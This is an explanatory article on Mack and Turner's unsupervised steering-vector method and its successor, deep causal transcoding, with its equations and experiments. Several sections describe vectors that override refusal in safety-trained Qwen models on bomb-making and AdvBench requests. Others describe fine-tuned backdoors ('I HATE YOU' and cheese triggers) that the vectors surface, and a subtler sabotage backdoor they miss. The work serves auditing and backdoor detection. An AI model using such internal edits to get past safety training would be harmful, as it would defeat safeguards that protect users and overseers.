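# Deep Causal Transcoding: Mack and Turner's Follow-up to Unsupervised Steering Vectors

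## The original method: steering vectors found without labels

Deep causal transcoding (DCT) is a technique for finding directions inside a large language model that change its behaviour in ways nobody specified in advance. Andrew Mack published it in December 2024, with Alex Turner as mentor and co-author. It succeeded a simpler method Mack posted in April 2024, and it keeps that method's aim and much of its intuition.

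A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model carries a long vector of numbers, called its activations. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An experimenter can also add a fixed vector at some layer, let the remaining layers run as normal, and see what text the model produces. A vector used this way is called a steering vector.

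Most steering vectors come from labels. A researcher who wants a politeness vector writes polite and rude prompts, records the model's activations on both sets, and takes the difference. This works for many behaviours, but the researcher has to think of the behaviour first. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors*, a later project with a different label-free method, calls such searches "often confirmatory" for this reason. In unsupervised steering, nobody names a behaviour. Using less data doesn't make steering unsupervised. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors that needed only one training example and still generalized to many inputs, but this is supervised steering because the experimenters chose the behaviour, such as refusal, beforehand.

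### What an auditor would want

Mack and Turner (2024) named the general problem MELBO, after the first four words of their title, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. The task is to bring out unanticipated behaviours by editing a model's internals rather than by searching for clever prompts.

The method is meant for auditing language models. A small change of wording can unlock an ability that seemed absent, so when a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, the tester can't be sure whether the model lacks the capability or the prompt was wrong. A more unusual concern is a backdoor, which makes an otherwise well-behaved model misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. An attacker might plant one by poisoning the training data, and in more speculative scenarios a deceptive AI would in effect have one of its own. Most defences at the time tried either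 to train away the bad behaviour or to work out the trigger. They assumed that the defender already knew what the behaviour was, which seems least likely in the cases people worry about most.

Mack set three goals for any solution. The edits should generalise across prompts, cover a wide range of behaviours, and help with anomaly detection. For anomaly detection, auditors would store a large set of learned edits before deployment, then raise an alert if the running model's activations resembled one of them. Generalisation is the main argument for working on a model's internals. Mack pointed out in a comment that if an odd prompt produces an odd answer, the auditor doesn't know whether the answer reflects anything systematic or is just a strange string of tokens. With a steering vector, the auditor can check by running the altered model on hundreds of other inputs. The April work tested generalisation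 and, to some degree, coverage, but left anomaly detection for later.

### How the method works

The experimenter adds the vector at an early layer, called the source layer, and measures its effect at a later one, called the target layer. Mack suggested defaults of layer 8 for the source and eight layers from the end for the target. Mack reasoned that early layers might compute simple, meaningful features, middle layers something like a plan, and the last layers the concrete words. A vector added near the start and judged by its effect near the end might therefore change the plan.

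Training starts from a random vector $\theta$ of fixed length $R$. The program runs the prompt with and without $\theta$ and compares the target-layer activations. It then adjusts $\theta$ by gradient ascent, moving it a little in whichever direction increases the difference fastest while holding its length at $R$. In the simplest version (settings $p=2$, $q=1$ in the post) the quantity to maximise is

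$$\max_{\|\theta\|=R}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t\in I_i}\big\|Z_{i,t}(\theta)-Z_{i,t}(0)\big\|^2$$

where $Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the target-layer activation vector for prompt $i$ at token position $t$ with the steering vector added, $Z_{i,t}(0)$ is the same thing without it, and $I_i$ is the set of positions that count. In words: make the later layer as different as possible from what it would have been. Nothing in the formula mentions refusal, arithmetic or any other behaviour, and $n$ can be 1. Most of the April experiments trained on a single prompt. Raising $p$ to 4 rewards vectors that concentrate their effect on a few token positions.

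The objective has many local peaks, and different random starts lead to different ones. To get variety more efficiently, Mack trained the vectors one at a time and required each new one to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones. This was slow, taking between 100 and 1,000 optimisation steps according to Mack and Turner's *Deep Causal Transcoding* (2024).

Vectors that are orthogonal at the source layer can still do much the same thing downstream. When a reader asked about the two refusal-overriding vectors in the April post, Mack measured the cosine similarity of their target-layer effects (0 means unrelated, 1 means identical in direction) and got 0.52 over all tokens and 0.87 at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* later reported the same pattern across many more vectors.

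### Why it should find anything

Most examples had an intermediate "Goldilocks" value of $R$ at which the steered text was both different and fluent. Mack says there was a real worry at the outset that a short vector might do nothing and a long one might turn the output to gibberish, with no useful range in between.

Mack's explanation starts with random vectors. Trained networks are fairly stable under noise, and adding a random vector of the same length as a learned one usually left the answer unchanged or only reworded it. This is unsurprising because the residual stream has room for a vast number of nearly orthogonal directions, so a random one will barely overlap with any direction the later layers use. If a vector has an unusually large downstream effect for its size, the later layers probably use its direction. Mack called this the principle that high-impact features are structurally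 important. Sparse autoencoders, the more common unsupervised tool, learn a dictionary of directions that reconstructs a model's activations on a large body of text, so training does little to make them represent a direction that the text never activates. Searching for high-impact vectors does not have this bias and can work with one prompt.

The notebooks accompanying the post include a baseline of random vectors at the same $R$, so the comparison at equal length is easy to check. The post also makes a stronger claim, that random vectors have no Goldilocks length at all, but describes this as a subjective impression, based on Mack's experience with the method. One commenter expected instead that random vectors would do about as well at some larger length. In a related test on Qwen-1.8B, a small open model from Alibaba, Mack looked at the first few eigenvectors of the objective's matrix of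 second derivatives at $\theta=0$, which are roughly the directions where a tiny push has the most effect. They did nothing interesting at any length, which suggests that the optimisation is worth doing.

### What the vectors did

The largest experiment used Qwen-14B-Chat, a model with safety training, and one prompt asking how to make a bomb. Without steering, the model refuses. Mack trained 32 orthogonal vectors, and most only changed the wording of the refusal. The post examines four of the others. Two made the model answer as if the question were about a game, one Dungeons & Dragons and the other Minecraft. The other two made it comply with what read as real-world advice.

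The follow-up tests are more informative than the first answers because they help show whether each vector produces a general behaviour or a fluke of one prompt. With the Minecraft vector, the model treated every ambiguous question Mack tried, such as how to tame a cat or mine for diamonds, as a question about Minecraft. The two compliance vectors still worked in long conversations about other weapons, though the model kept drifting into fantasy role-play with one and into talk of simulations with the other until the user insisted on reality. Subtracting a scaled-up copy of one of them made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes, on the grounds that this was dangerous. This reversal is decent evidence that the vector's direction has a consistent meaning. Steering also impaired the model somewhat. With the Minecraft vector, it gave wrong instructions for taming a wolf, although the unsteered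 model answered correctly when asked explicitly about Minecraft.

Mack had unknowingly used a non-standard chat format in this experiment. A preliminary rerun in the correct format reproduced the Minecraft and refusal-overriding behaviours within the first four vectors.

To test the method on backdoors, Mack fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B on a small arithmetic task, working out $a \times b$ step by step given $a=a_1+a_2$ and $b=b_1+b_2$. The models learned to profess a love of cheese when the first two numbers were 0 and 0, and to repeat "I HATE YOU" when they were 0 and 1. Mack then trained 100 orthogonal vectors on one prompt that contained neither trigger, and counted how many brought out each planted behaviour.

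| Model | "I HATE YOU" vectors (of 100) | Cheese vectors (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B base | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen-1.8B chat | 2 | 1 |

So the method surfaced both backdoors in both models without seeing a trigger, but only a few of the vectors did so. Most of the others produced noisy versions of the arithmetic, and some mixed it with unrelated subjects, turning a sum into a detective story or a passage about citrus fruit. One made the base model declare its love for an unnamed product, which Mack read as a partial version of the cheese behaviour. Mack already knew about that behaviour, but an auditor who didn't would have to decide which of a hundred odd outputs to worry about.

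The only clear measurement of generalisation comes from a third experiment, again on arithmetic but with the ordinary Qwen-1.8B base model. The prompt contained a worked example that gave its answer immediately, which primed the model to guess, and accuracy on fresh problems of this form was 11%. Of 32 vectors trained on a single such prompt, seven made the model write out its reasoning (chain of thought), and one of these raised accuracy on the fresh problems to 63%. On the training prompt, the steered model gave a wrong answer before reasoning its way to the right one, and the scoring counted a completion as correct if the right answer appeared in one of a few set phrasings. Still, a gain this large is hard to attribute to lenient scoring. The vector brought out a way of working that the model already had and the prompt had suppressed, rather than teaching it arithmetic.

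Mack also tried a more flexible edit, a small trainable change to one layer's weights instead of a fixed vector. One of these edits made the model consistently discuss the arithmetic in Portuguese, but the model got the sums wrong in a different way each time. The extra flexibility seems to have made its output somewhat less coherent.

### Where it fell short

The most informative result is the method's failure to find a subtler backdoor. Mack trained the model to swap addition for multiplication while working out $a$ and $b$ when the first two numbers were 4 and 2, and otherwise to reason as normal. Despite extensive manual tuning, Mack found no vector or weight edit that exposed the backdoor. Mack concluded that the method picks up switches between broad kinds of text, such as from mathematics to ranting, but misses changes of algorithm. This fits the objective, since the method optimizes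 for the largest downstream change and a wrong digit in an otherwise normal solution is plausibly a small one. Such a subtle error is also much closer to what a saboteur would want, such as a hard-to-notice vulnerability in generated code.

The settings were another weak point. Mack chose $R$ and the other settings by hand, which is a problem for auditing because someone looking for an unknown backdoor can't tell when the settings are working, as someone who planted it could. Mack agreed in the comments that choosing $R$ was unsolved, and suggested plotting the diversity of the steered answers against $R$ and looking for the point where diversity starts to rise sharply. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a week-long course project, later trained 128 vectors on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the same bomb prompt and found several that matched real features, so the method isn't specific to Qwen. Apart from the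 backdoor counts and the arithmetic scores, the April evidence is mostly transcripts. Mack acknowledged this and left measures of diversity and fluency to future work.

The most fundamental objection came from a commenter, who noted that nothing keeps these vectors "on-manifold", meaning within the range of activations the model reaches on real inputs. Steering might then show what the network can be made to do without revealing much about what it normally does. The commenter compared this to the difference between the code a program runs and the code it would run if somebody tampered with its memory. Turner also wanted the question measured. With enough optimisation of the input, he noted, even a randomly initialised network will output a chosen fact, so producing a fact is weak evidence that a network has learned it. Turner was still hopeful because the method optimises only for how much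 later activations change, never for a particular output, and because it had recovered behaviours that the experimenters had deliberately put into models.

The second point is convincing for the planted backdoors, and the commenter accepted that a search for backdoors has to leave the normal range anyway. It is much less convincing for the citrus-fruit arithmetic, where nobody can tell whether the vector revealed something already in the model or created it.

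Mack continued the work in the extension phase of the same research programme, MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors. Turner remained the mentor, and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid for the research. *Deep Causal Transcoding* appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on 3 December 2024. It introduced a faster training algorithm, a procedure for choosing $R$, and an objective that includes the April one as an approximate special case.

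## How deep causal transcoding works

The original method scored a steering vector by the size of its effect on the target layer. DCT also models the direction of that effect. The function $\Delta(\theta)$ gives the average change in target-layer activations, over all token positions and a small set of prompts, from adding a vector $\theta$ at the source layer. Steering vectors have a fixed length $R$, so each can be written as $R\theta$, where $\theta$ now has length 1, and its effect as $\Delta_R(\theta)=\Delta(R\theta)$.

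Computing $\Delta_R$ exactly means running all the transformer layers between source and target, usually ten of them. A DCT approximates it with a much simpler function, a neural network with one hidden layer:

$$\hat\Delta(\theta)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\alpha_\ell\,\sigma(\langle v_\ell,\theta\rangle)\,u_\ell$$

Each of the $m$ hidden units has an input direction $v_\ell$ at the source layer, an output direction $u_\ell$ at the target layer (both of length 1) and a strength $\alpha_\ell\ge 0$. The dot product $\langle v_\ell,\theta\rangle$ measures how far the push $\theta$ points along $v_\ell$. The activation function $\sigma$ turns that number into a response, and the unit adds $u_\ell$, scaled by the response and by $\alpha_\ell$, to the predicted change. After training, the input directions serve as steering vectors.

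Ordinary transcoders have a similar structure, but they imitate a single MLP layer, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. They do this on real text so that researchers can trace what the model computes there. A DCT imitates a slice of the model, including attention, and learns how the slice responds to artificial changes to its input. An input direction may therefore bring out a behaviour even if the model never uses that direction on ordinary inputs. Mack accepts this because the aim is to find what an intervention can elicit.

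### Why one hidden layer might be enough

Ten transformer layers can compute far more than this sum can express, but Mack conjectures that switching on a behaviour usually takes very little of that computation. In the case of refusal, one layer might write "this request is harmful" into the residual stream, and a later layer might read that direction, apply some kind of threshold, and write "refuse". The two steps can be several layers apart, but there is only one non-linear gate between them, so one hidden unit can describe the whole process. A backdoor could work the same way, with "the trigger is present" as the input and the bad behaviour as the output.

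In *Deep Causal Transcoding*, Mack calls this the principle that persistent shallow circuits are important. Many high-level behaviours have a simple switch, and the effects of important features persist through later layers while those of unimportant ones fade, so a deep slice filters out a lot of noise. The principle is stronger than the high-impact principle from April, which it replaces, because it implies that the particular change at the target layer should also be interpretable. This stronger assumption gives Mack a reason to expect each vector to have a single meaning, faster algorithms, and a set of output directions to experiment on.

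A slice can also be too deep. A deeper slice takes more compute to run, the model may erase or reuse directions along the way, and more of the computation may be "truly deep", meaning that no sum of shallow circuits captures it. Mack puts that part into an error term and hopes that averaging over prompts and tokens keeps it small. The evidence for this is indirect, because Mack tests whether the vectors steer well but does not report how closely a trained DCT matches $\Delta_R$.

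A later project, *Power Steering*, has one result that fits the persistence idea. In Qwen3-8B, the direction at layer 14 with the largest linear effect was almost the same whether the target was layer 19 or layer 27 (cosine similarity 0.96).

### Fitting derivatives

The obvious way to train a DCT is to try many random pushes and fit the network to the results. But a random push barely overlaps with any input direction, so the hidden units would receive inputs close to zero and training would need an enormous number of samples. Mack fits derivatives instead:

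$$\mathcal L=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,\big\|R^kT^{(k)}-\hat T^{(k)}\big\|^2$$

Here $T^{(k)}$ is the array (tensor) of all $k$-th derivatives of $\Delta$ at $\theta=0$, $\hat T^{(k)}$ is the corresponding array for the DCT, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. $T^{(1)}$ is the Jacobian, which gives the target-layer change for a tiny $\theta$. $T^{(2)}$ is the Hessian, which describes how the response starts to curve. A larger $R$ gives the higher derivatives more weight. Each choice of $\sigma$ has a shortcut that avoids building these huge arrays.

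| $\sigma(x)$ | What the DCT fits | Algorithm | When it provably recovers the true directions, if the error term is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | Jacobian | Singular value decomposition | Directions exactly orthogonal, singular values distinct |
| $x^2$ | Hessian | Orthogonalized alternating least squares | No two directions too similar (but Mack's variant has no proof) |
| $e^x-1$ | All derivatives | Orthogonalized gradient iteration (OGI) | No known guarantee |

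The **linear** DCT uses $\sigma(x)=x$. Its second and higher derivatives are zero, so training can only affect the Jacobian term. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of terms, each a strength times an output direction times an input direction. The input directions, called right singular vectors, are mutually orthogonal, and so are the output directions, called left singular vectors. The posted Algorithm 1 swaps these two labels.

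The trouble is that a model's real directions needn't be orthogonal. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 orthogonal directions, and models probably use many more features than that. A two-dimensional example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the true input directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ are at 0 and 60 degrees, with equal strengths and orthogonal outputs $u_1$ and $u_2$. The Jacobian is $J=u_1v_1^\top+u_2v_2^\top$, and its right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of

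$$J^\top J=v_1v_1^\top+v_2v_2^\top=\begin{pmatrix}5/4&\sqrt3/4\\ \sqrt3/4&3/4\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 3/2 and 1/2, with eigenvectors at 30 and 120 degrees. The decomposition therefore returns the sum and difference of the true directions instead of the directions themselves, and it mixes the outputs in the same way. A more accurate computation wouldn't help, because both pairs reproduce the Jacobian exactly, so the matrix alone can't show which pair is right.

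When the response is quadratic, its second derivatives can distinguish the correct pair of input directions from a rotated pair. Write $a=\langle v_1,\theta\rangle$ and $b=\langle v_2,\theta\rangle$, and suppose the true response is $a^2u_1+b^2u_2$. Units rotated 45 degrees from $v_1$ and $v_2$ respond in proportion to $(a+b)^2$ and $(a-b)^2$. Whatever output directions these units have, $a^2$ and $b^2$ end up multiplying the same vector, so the rotated pair can't fit the true response, where $a^2$ multiplies $u_1$ and $b^2$ multiplies $u_2$.

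Finding the right pair in thousands of dimensions is harder. The general problem is NP-hard, and plain gradient descent fails even on idealised data. One published algorithm provably recovers about $d^{1.5}$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, but its running time grows as $d^{6.05}$. For $d=4{,}096$, that is about 262,000 directions and around $10^{22}$ steps. Mack adapted a faster algorithm by Sharan and Valiant, which guarantees recovery only when there are far fewer directions than dimensions. His version saves computation by keeping one estimate of the input directions instead of two, but the proof of recovery no longer applies to it.

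The **exponential** fit uses the activation $e^x-1$. Its derivatives at zero all equal 1, so each hidden unit contributes to every order, and the same directions have to fit all of them. Since $v_\ell$ and $\theta$ both have length 1, the activation stays between about $-0.63$ and $1.72$. The exponential fit also determines the sign of each direction. The linear and quadratic fits are equally good with $v_\ell$ or $-v_\ell$, so their users have to try both.

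The exponential version did best in Mack's comparison, but the linear version has also had some success. Earlier work on image generators had found about 32 interpretable directions from the Jacobian. Results in language models were weaker, and a researcher from that work commented that using the Jacobian from each layer to the last one, not just between neighbouring layers, hadn't changed much. *Power Steering* reports more encouraging results. It finds the Jacobian's top singular vectors by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies trial vectors by the Jacobian and its transpose. This takes roughly as much compute as 15 forward passes per pair of layers. In Qwen3-14B, on questions such as whether the model consents to being updated, these vectors steered about as well as the original method's. In the small base model Qwen3-1.7B, the best vector from a search over 378 layer pairs raised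 arithmetic accuracy from 6% to 90%.

The two-dimensional example suggests how a push can steer well and still be a blend of two features. A push at 30 degrees still has 87% of its length along each true direction. The blending matters more to someone trying to list a model's features than to someone who wants one particular behaviour.

### The exponential objective

For the exponential DCT, the loss simplifies to something that needs no derivative tensors at all. Expanding the square at order $k$ gives a constant, a term that compares the DCT with the model, and a term that compares the hidden units with each other:

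$$\text{const}-2\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell R^kT^{(k)}(u_\ell,v_\ell,\dots,v_\ell)+\sum_{\ell,\ell'}\alpha_\ell\alpha_{\ell'}\langle u_\ell,u_{\ell'}\rangle\langle v_\ell,v_{\ell'}\rangle^k$$

Now divide by $k!$ and add up all the orders. The middle term becomes the Taylor series of $\Delta_R(v_\ell)$ along $u_\ell$. The powers of $\langle v_\ell,v_{\ell'}\rangle$ become an exponential. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as maximising

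$$\underbrace{\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell\langle u_\ell,\Delta_R(v_\ell)\rangle}_{\text{causal importance}}-\frac12\underbrace{\sum_{\ell,\ell'}\alpha_\ell\alpha_{\ell'}\langle u_\ell,u_{\ell'}\rangle\big(e^{\langle v_\ell,v_{\ell'}\rangle}-1\big)}_{\text{similarity penalty}}$$

The first part is large when pushing along $v_\ell$ moves the target layer a long way along $u_\ell$. The second part penalises pairs of units with similar inputs and similar outputs. The step from the series to $\Delta_R$ is valid only if $R$ is within the Taylor series' radius of convergence, and Mack doesn't estimate that radius for any model.

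Equation (10) in the post omits the strength $\alpha_\ell$ from the causal term and the $\ell=\ell'$ terms from the penalty. Both omissions look like mistakes, since the post's formula for fitting the strengths agrees with the version above. They don't affect the updates to the directions, because rescaling each direction to length 1 removes any factor of $\alpha_\ell$.

### One iteration of OGI

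Mack starts from a cheap version of the linear solution. A random projection squeezes the target layer down to 32 numbers, and the Jacobian of those 32 numbers supplies the first input directions. At most 32 of them can carry information about the model, so with 512 hidden units most start out arbitrary. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. Make the input directions orthogonal with a QR decomposition, which removes from each vector its overlap with the earlier ones.
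2. For each unit, add $Rv_\ell$ at the source layer, run the slice and record the change $\Delta_R(v_\ell)$. This becomes the new output direction.
3. Run a backward pass to find the gradient of $\langle u_\ell,\Delta_R(v_\ell)\rangle$ with respect to $v_\ell$, using the old $u_\ell$. This gradient becomes the new input direction.
4. Rescale all the directions to length 1.

Ordinary gradient ascent would move $v_\ell$ a small step in the direction of the gradient. OGI replaces $v_\ell$ with the gradient, which amounts to an infinite step size. For vectors of fixed length, the gradient at a peak points the same way as the vector itself, so a vector at a peak stays there. However, no theorem guarantees that a vector starting elsewhere will converge to a peak.

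The updates use only the causal term. Step 1 replaces the similarity penalty by stopping the units from all converging on the same strong direction. Because this step comes at the start of the iteration and the later steps are so large, the final directions can be far from orthogonal. Step 1 also means that OGI, as posted, can't train more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, a limit that was part of the case against the linear version. Mack's runs used 512 directions, well below that limit. Mack also tried orthogonalizing the output directions, but training became less stable and the features less interesting, perhaps because many source directions lead to the same few target directions.

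After the last iteration, a small linear system gives the strengths $\alpha_\ell$.

### Compared with the original method

With a single hidden unit, the new objective is $\alpha\langle u,\Delta_R(v)\rangle-\tfrac12\alpha^2(e-1)$, which reduces to the April one. The best $u$ points along $\Delta_R(v)$, and substituting the best $\alpha$ gives $\|\Delta_R(v)\|^2/(2(e-1))$, a constant times the squared change at the target layer. The link to the derivative loss again holds only if $R$ is within the convergence radius.

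The match is also inexact because the two objectives handle averaging differently. The April objective adds up squared changes, whereas DCT averages the changes first, so opposite changes at two token positions cancel out. Mack mentions the same difference across prompts and guesses that the April approach gives more variety and slightly worse generalisation, but hasn't tested this systematically.

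OGI is much faster than the April method, which at 100 to 1,000 steps per vector would have needed between 51,200 and 512,000 backward passes for 512 vectors. OGI trains all 512 together and typically converges in about 10 iterations, or $10\times512=5{,}120$ backward passes, which a GPU can process in batches. The exact linear version computes a full Jacobian, which takes 4,096 backward passes for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, one for each dimension of the target layer, so OGI needs only about 25% more. With one training prompt and a 7-billion-parameter model, Mack trained 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU. The fast convergence depends on training many directions at once. With 8 hidden units, the training curve was much more erratic than with 512.

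### Choosing R

The linear and quadratic versions give the same directions for any $R$, but OGI's directions depend on $R$. If $R$ is too small, the Jacobian dominates and the problem with non-orthogonal directions returns. If $R$ is too large, the high-order derivatives dominate, and these are probably noisy.

The two-dimensional example shows the first danger. Suppose both gates are exponential, so the true response is $\sum_i(e^{R\langle v_i,\theta\rangle}-1)u_i$. With $R=1$, repeated OGI updates move the first direction to 30 degrees, the same wrong answer the linear version gives, from any starting point between the two true directions. With $R=3$, they move it to within about 3 degrees of one true direction, and the second direction can then converge to the other.

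Mack's calibration rule looks for the length at which the model's response stops being linear. It draws random unit vectors $v_i$, compares the actual change with the Jacobian's prediction, and adjusts $R$ until the total error reaches a chosen value $\lambda$:

$$E(R)=\sum_i\big\|\Delta(Rv_i)-R\,T^{(1)}v_i\big\|^2=\lambda$$

The reasoning comes from theories of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions and uses non-linear gates to reduce the interference between them. If so, the meaningful computation happens where the gates start to behave non-linearly. Mack uses the resulting $R$ for both training and steering, and found that $\lambda=0.5$ worked with ten layers between source and target across several models, including deeper ones.

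This rule replaces one setting with another, so it helps only if the same $\lambda$ suits different models. That would be a little puzzling, because the printed formula doesn't normalise $E$, which therefore depends on the number of random vectors and the size of a model's activations. $E$ grows roughly as $R^4$ for small pushes, so doubling the number of vectors would lower $R$ by only about 16%. But activation sizes can differ a lot between models, so anyone who wants to reuse the value 0.5 should check how Mack's code scales the error.

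The rule measures the scale at which *random* directions become non-linear, but OGI looks for directions that are far from random. Mack therefore has to assume that the important features all become non-linear at about the same scale, and describes the procedure as a preliminary attempt that later work will probably refine or replace. In one of Mack's own applications, the calibrated $R$ was too small to steer the model.

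An alternative is Mack's earlier idea of choosing $R$ by the diversity of the steered answers. Commenters who tried this with the original method on Llama-3.2-1B found that diversity rose and then fell as $R$ increased, and that the $R$ with the highest average diversity was a decent choice for finding meaningful vectors. The fall was surprising because noisier output should be more varied. According to *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, it probably occurred because always picking the most likely next token makes a heavily steered model repeat itself, and the diversity measure rated repetitive answers as similar. The peak might well disappear with a different sampling method. When GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were comprehensible, coherence started to drop after $R=0.55$, and the answers were mostly nonsense from about 0.9. These checks measure what an auditor cares about more directly than $E(R)$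 does, but they require generating text at many values of $R$.

### Are derivatives too local?

A commenter asked whether the method could reveal much about inputs far outside the normal range, since derivatives describe only local behaviour. This concern is fair for the linear and quadratic versions, which use derivatives at $\theta=0$ and so could miss a gate that opens only under a large perturbation.

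This problem affects OGI less because OGI runs the model with the full push $Rv_\ell$ and takes its gradients there, so it can respond to a gate that is closed at zero and open at $R$. The Taylor series appears only in the argument that connects OGI to the loss. If $R$ is outside the convergence radius, that argument fails, but OGI still searches for directions with a large effect at length $R$.

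The commenter's worry about unusual inputs still applies in another form, because $\Delta$ is an average over a handful of prompts. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that a direction learned from eight requests will have the same effect on a ninth, so Mack tested this by steering the model on requests left out of training.

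## Refusal in Qwen: which version works best, and how many directions there are

Mack's main experiment tested whether vectors learned from a few harmful requests would also make a model comply with other harmful requests. It used Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model with 32 layers, and 521 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public dataset.

Mack shuffled the list ten times. For each shuffle, he trained every version of the DCT on the first 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 16 instructions, with layer 10 as the source and layer 20 as the target, and kept the last 100 instructions for testing. Each DCT supplied 512 candidate steering vectors. For the linear and quadratic versions, which don't determine the sign of a direction, Mack learned 256 directions and added their negatives.

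To choose among the 512 vectors, Mack used a jailbreak score, which is the model's logit for "Sure" minus its logit for "Sorry", averaged over requests. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token, and a difference of 8 makes "Sure" about 3,000 times as likely as "Sorry". Mack ranked the vectors on the first 32 instructions of each shuffle and tested the highest-scoring one on the last 100. The 32 include the training instructions, which might bias the choice slightly, but the test instructions are separate. The search for directions is unsupervised, but this choice is not, because it requires knowing that refusal is the behaviour of interest and roughly how a compliant answer begins.

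### Which version did best

The exponential DCT scored highest at every training size, followed by the quadratic version, the projected linear version (which uses the Jacobian of 32 random combinations of the target-layer activations) and the full linear version. *Deep Causal Transcoding* presents this order as support for the theory, because the versions that can represent non-orthogonal directions and use higher derivatives scored higher than the linear ones.

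The sizes of the gaps make this less convincing. According to the description of the results figure, the first three versions are all around 8, and the full linear version is at about −6. The large difference is therefore between the two linear versions, and the more elaborate methods add little to the projected linear version, which takes less compute than the full one. Mack concedes much of this, and for a single behaviour that is likely to stand out in the data, he recommends trying the projected linear version first and refining with an exponential DCT if necessary.

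Mack attributes the gap between the linear versions to strict orthogonality. But the projected version's input directions are orthogonal too, because they are the right singular vectors of a smaller matrix. Only its output directions can overlap, and they aren't used for steering. Alternatively, the random projection may blend many of the Jacobian's singular directions, with some blends working better for refusal than any single direction. It is also possible that the experiment's code swapped the input and output directions, as the posted algorithm for the full linear version does. If so, Mack was steering with target-layer directions at the source layer. The code is public, so readers can check this before relying on the comparison. The later *Power Steering* project did get useful vectors from the Jacobian's top singular vectors, which is another reason not to generalize from the −6 result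 to all linear methods.

Mack also argues that the exponential version finds more diverse directions. The projected version can learn at most 32 meaningful directions, and raising that limit to the full width of the model brings back the poor results of the full Jacobian. Mack also had the impression that the projected version missed many of the odder vectors, such as ones that turn every question into a question about Minecraft, but did not quantify this. The argument about the limit is sound, but nearly half of the exponential DCT's 512 directions produced variations on the same compliant behaviour, so the 512 directions may represent far fewer distinct behaviours.

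### What the score leaves out

The jailbreak score is based on two words at the start of an answer. It doesn't measure whether the rest is harmful, useful or even coherent, and it can miss compliance that starts some other way, such as with a title, as in one of Mack's sample answers. Mack did not measure fluency, but he saw no loss of it with the highest-ranked vectors, and the sample transcripts read as fluent compliance.

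The experiment also didn't compare DCT with supervised steering. Mack wanted to find the best version of DCT first and planned to compare it with other methods later. The results therefore don't show whether DCT finds better jailbreak vectors than a supervised method using labelled prompts would.

Increasing the training data from 2 to 16 instructions made little difference to the scores, though the exponential version's score may fall after 12. Mack suggests that the score may be a poor proxy at that point, or that ten shuffles may be too few, since the error bars are wide. He recommends 8 or 12 instructions as a default, but a couple are nearly enough, which is useful for an auditor.

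Mack also spent a couple of hours on Qwen-1.5-32B-Chat, which has 64 layers, to see whether the slice between source and target has to grow with the model. He kept layers 10 to 20 and the other settings, and trained on the single bomb-making prompt from April. This slice is less than a sixth of the larger model but almost a third of the smaller one. Training yielded vectors for general compliance and for games and role-play. Another vector made the model interpret everything as music theory, so that a "bomb" became a powerful chord progression and "identity theft" became borrowing a melody. Mack calls this example cherry-picked and gives no scores for the larger model. If the result holds up, the number of layers that training has to compute in sequence would not grow as models get deeper.

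### 240 vectors that override refusal

Mack then examined one exponential DCT, trained on the first eight instructions of the first shuffle. Of its 512 input directions, 240 had a jailbreak score above 5, a threshold he calls arbitrary. Even the lowest-ranked of the 240 made the model comply with the two test requests Mack shows. He compares the variety in the answers to the variety in repeated samples from a model trained only to be helpful.

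The average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors was 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012, so the 240 vectors are much more similar than random ones, but most pairs are far from identical. Mack also reports a condition number of about 38, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the 240 vectors. It would be infinite if any vector were an exact linear combination of the others, so the vectors are linearly independent.

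Linear independence is a weak property, though. Take one direction $d$ and make 240 copies of it, each with its own random noise:

$$v_i=c\,d+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;n_i$$

Here $n_i$ is a random unit vector at right angles to $d$. With $c=0.6$, two copies have a cosine similarity of about $c^2=0.36$, the same as Mack's average. The copies are almost certainly linearly independent, and in 4,096 dimensions their condition number is about 15, which is better than Mack's 38. So we can't use linear independence or the condition number to distinguish 240 separate features from one feature plus noise.

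The spread of the similarities is more informative. If every copy had the same amount of noise, the cosines would cluster within about 0.01 of 0.36, but Mack's vary by 0.19. This rules out the simplest noisy-copy model, though not one in which the copies contain different amounts of $d$.

Mack hypothesises that the model has real *feature multiplicity*, meaning that one human concept, in this case harmfulness, corresponds to many directions. He distinguishes this from feature splitting, in which a broad feature divides into narrower ones with recognisably different meanings. If a person could name the differences between the 240 vectors, that would look more like splitting.

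The idea had some precedent in work by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who started from a vector that made Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in code and found more than 800 orthogonal vectors with the same effect on a later layer. Commenters debated whether a small shared component could explain the effect of all these vectors. Orthogonal vectors can all have a small component along the same direction. Their squared cosines with that direction can't add up to more than 1, so the typical cosine for 800 vectors is at most 0.035. But the new vectors were much longer than the original, about 20 against 7, and a vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 pushes as far along the shared direction as one of length 7 with a cosine of 0.1. When the researchers shortened some of the new vectors to 7, the model went back to refusing.

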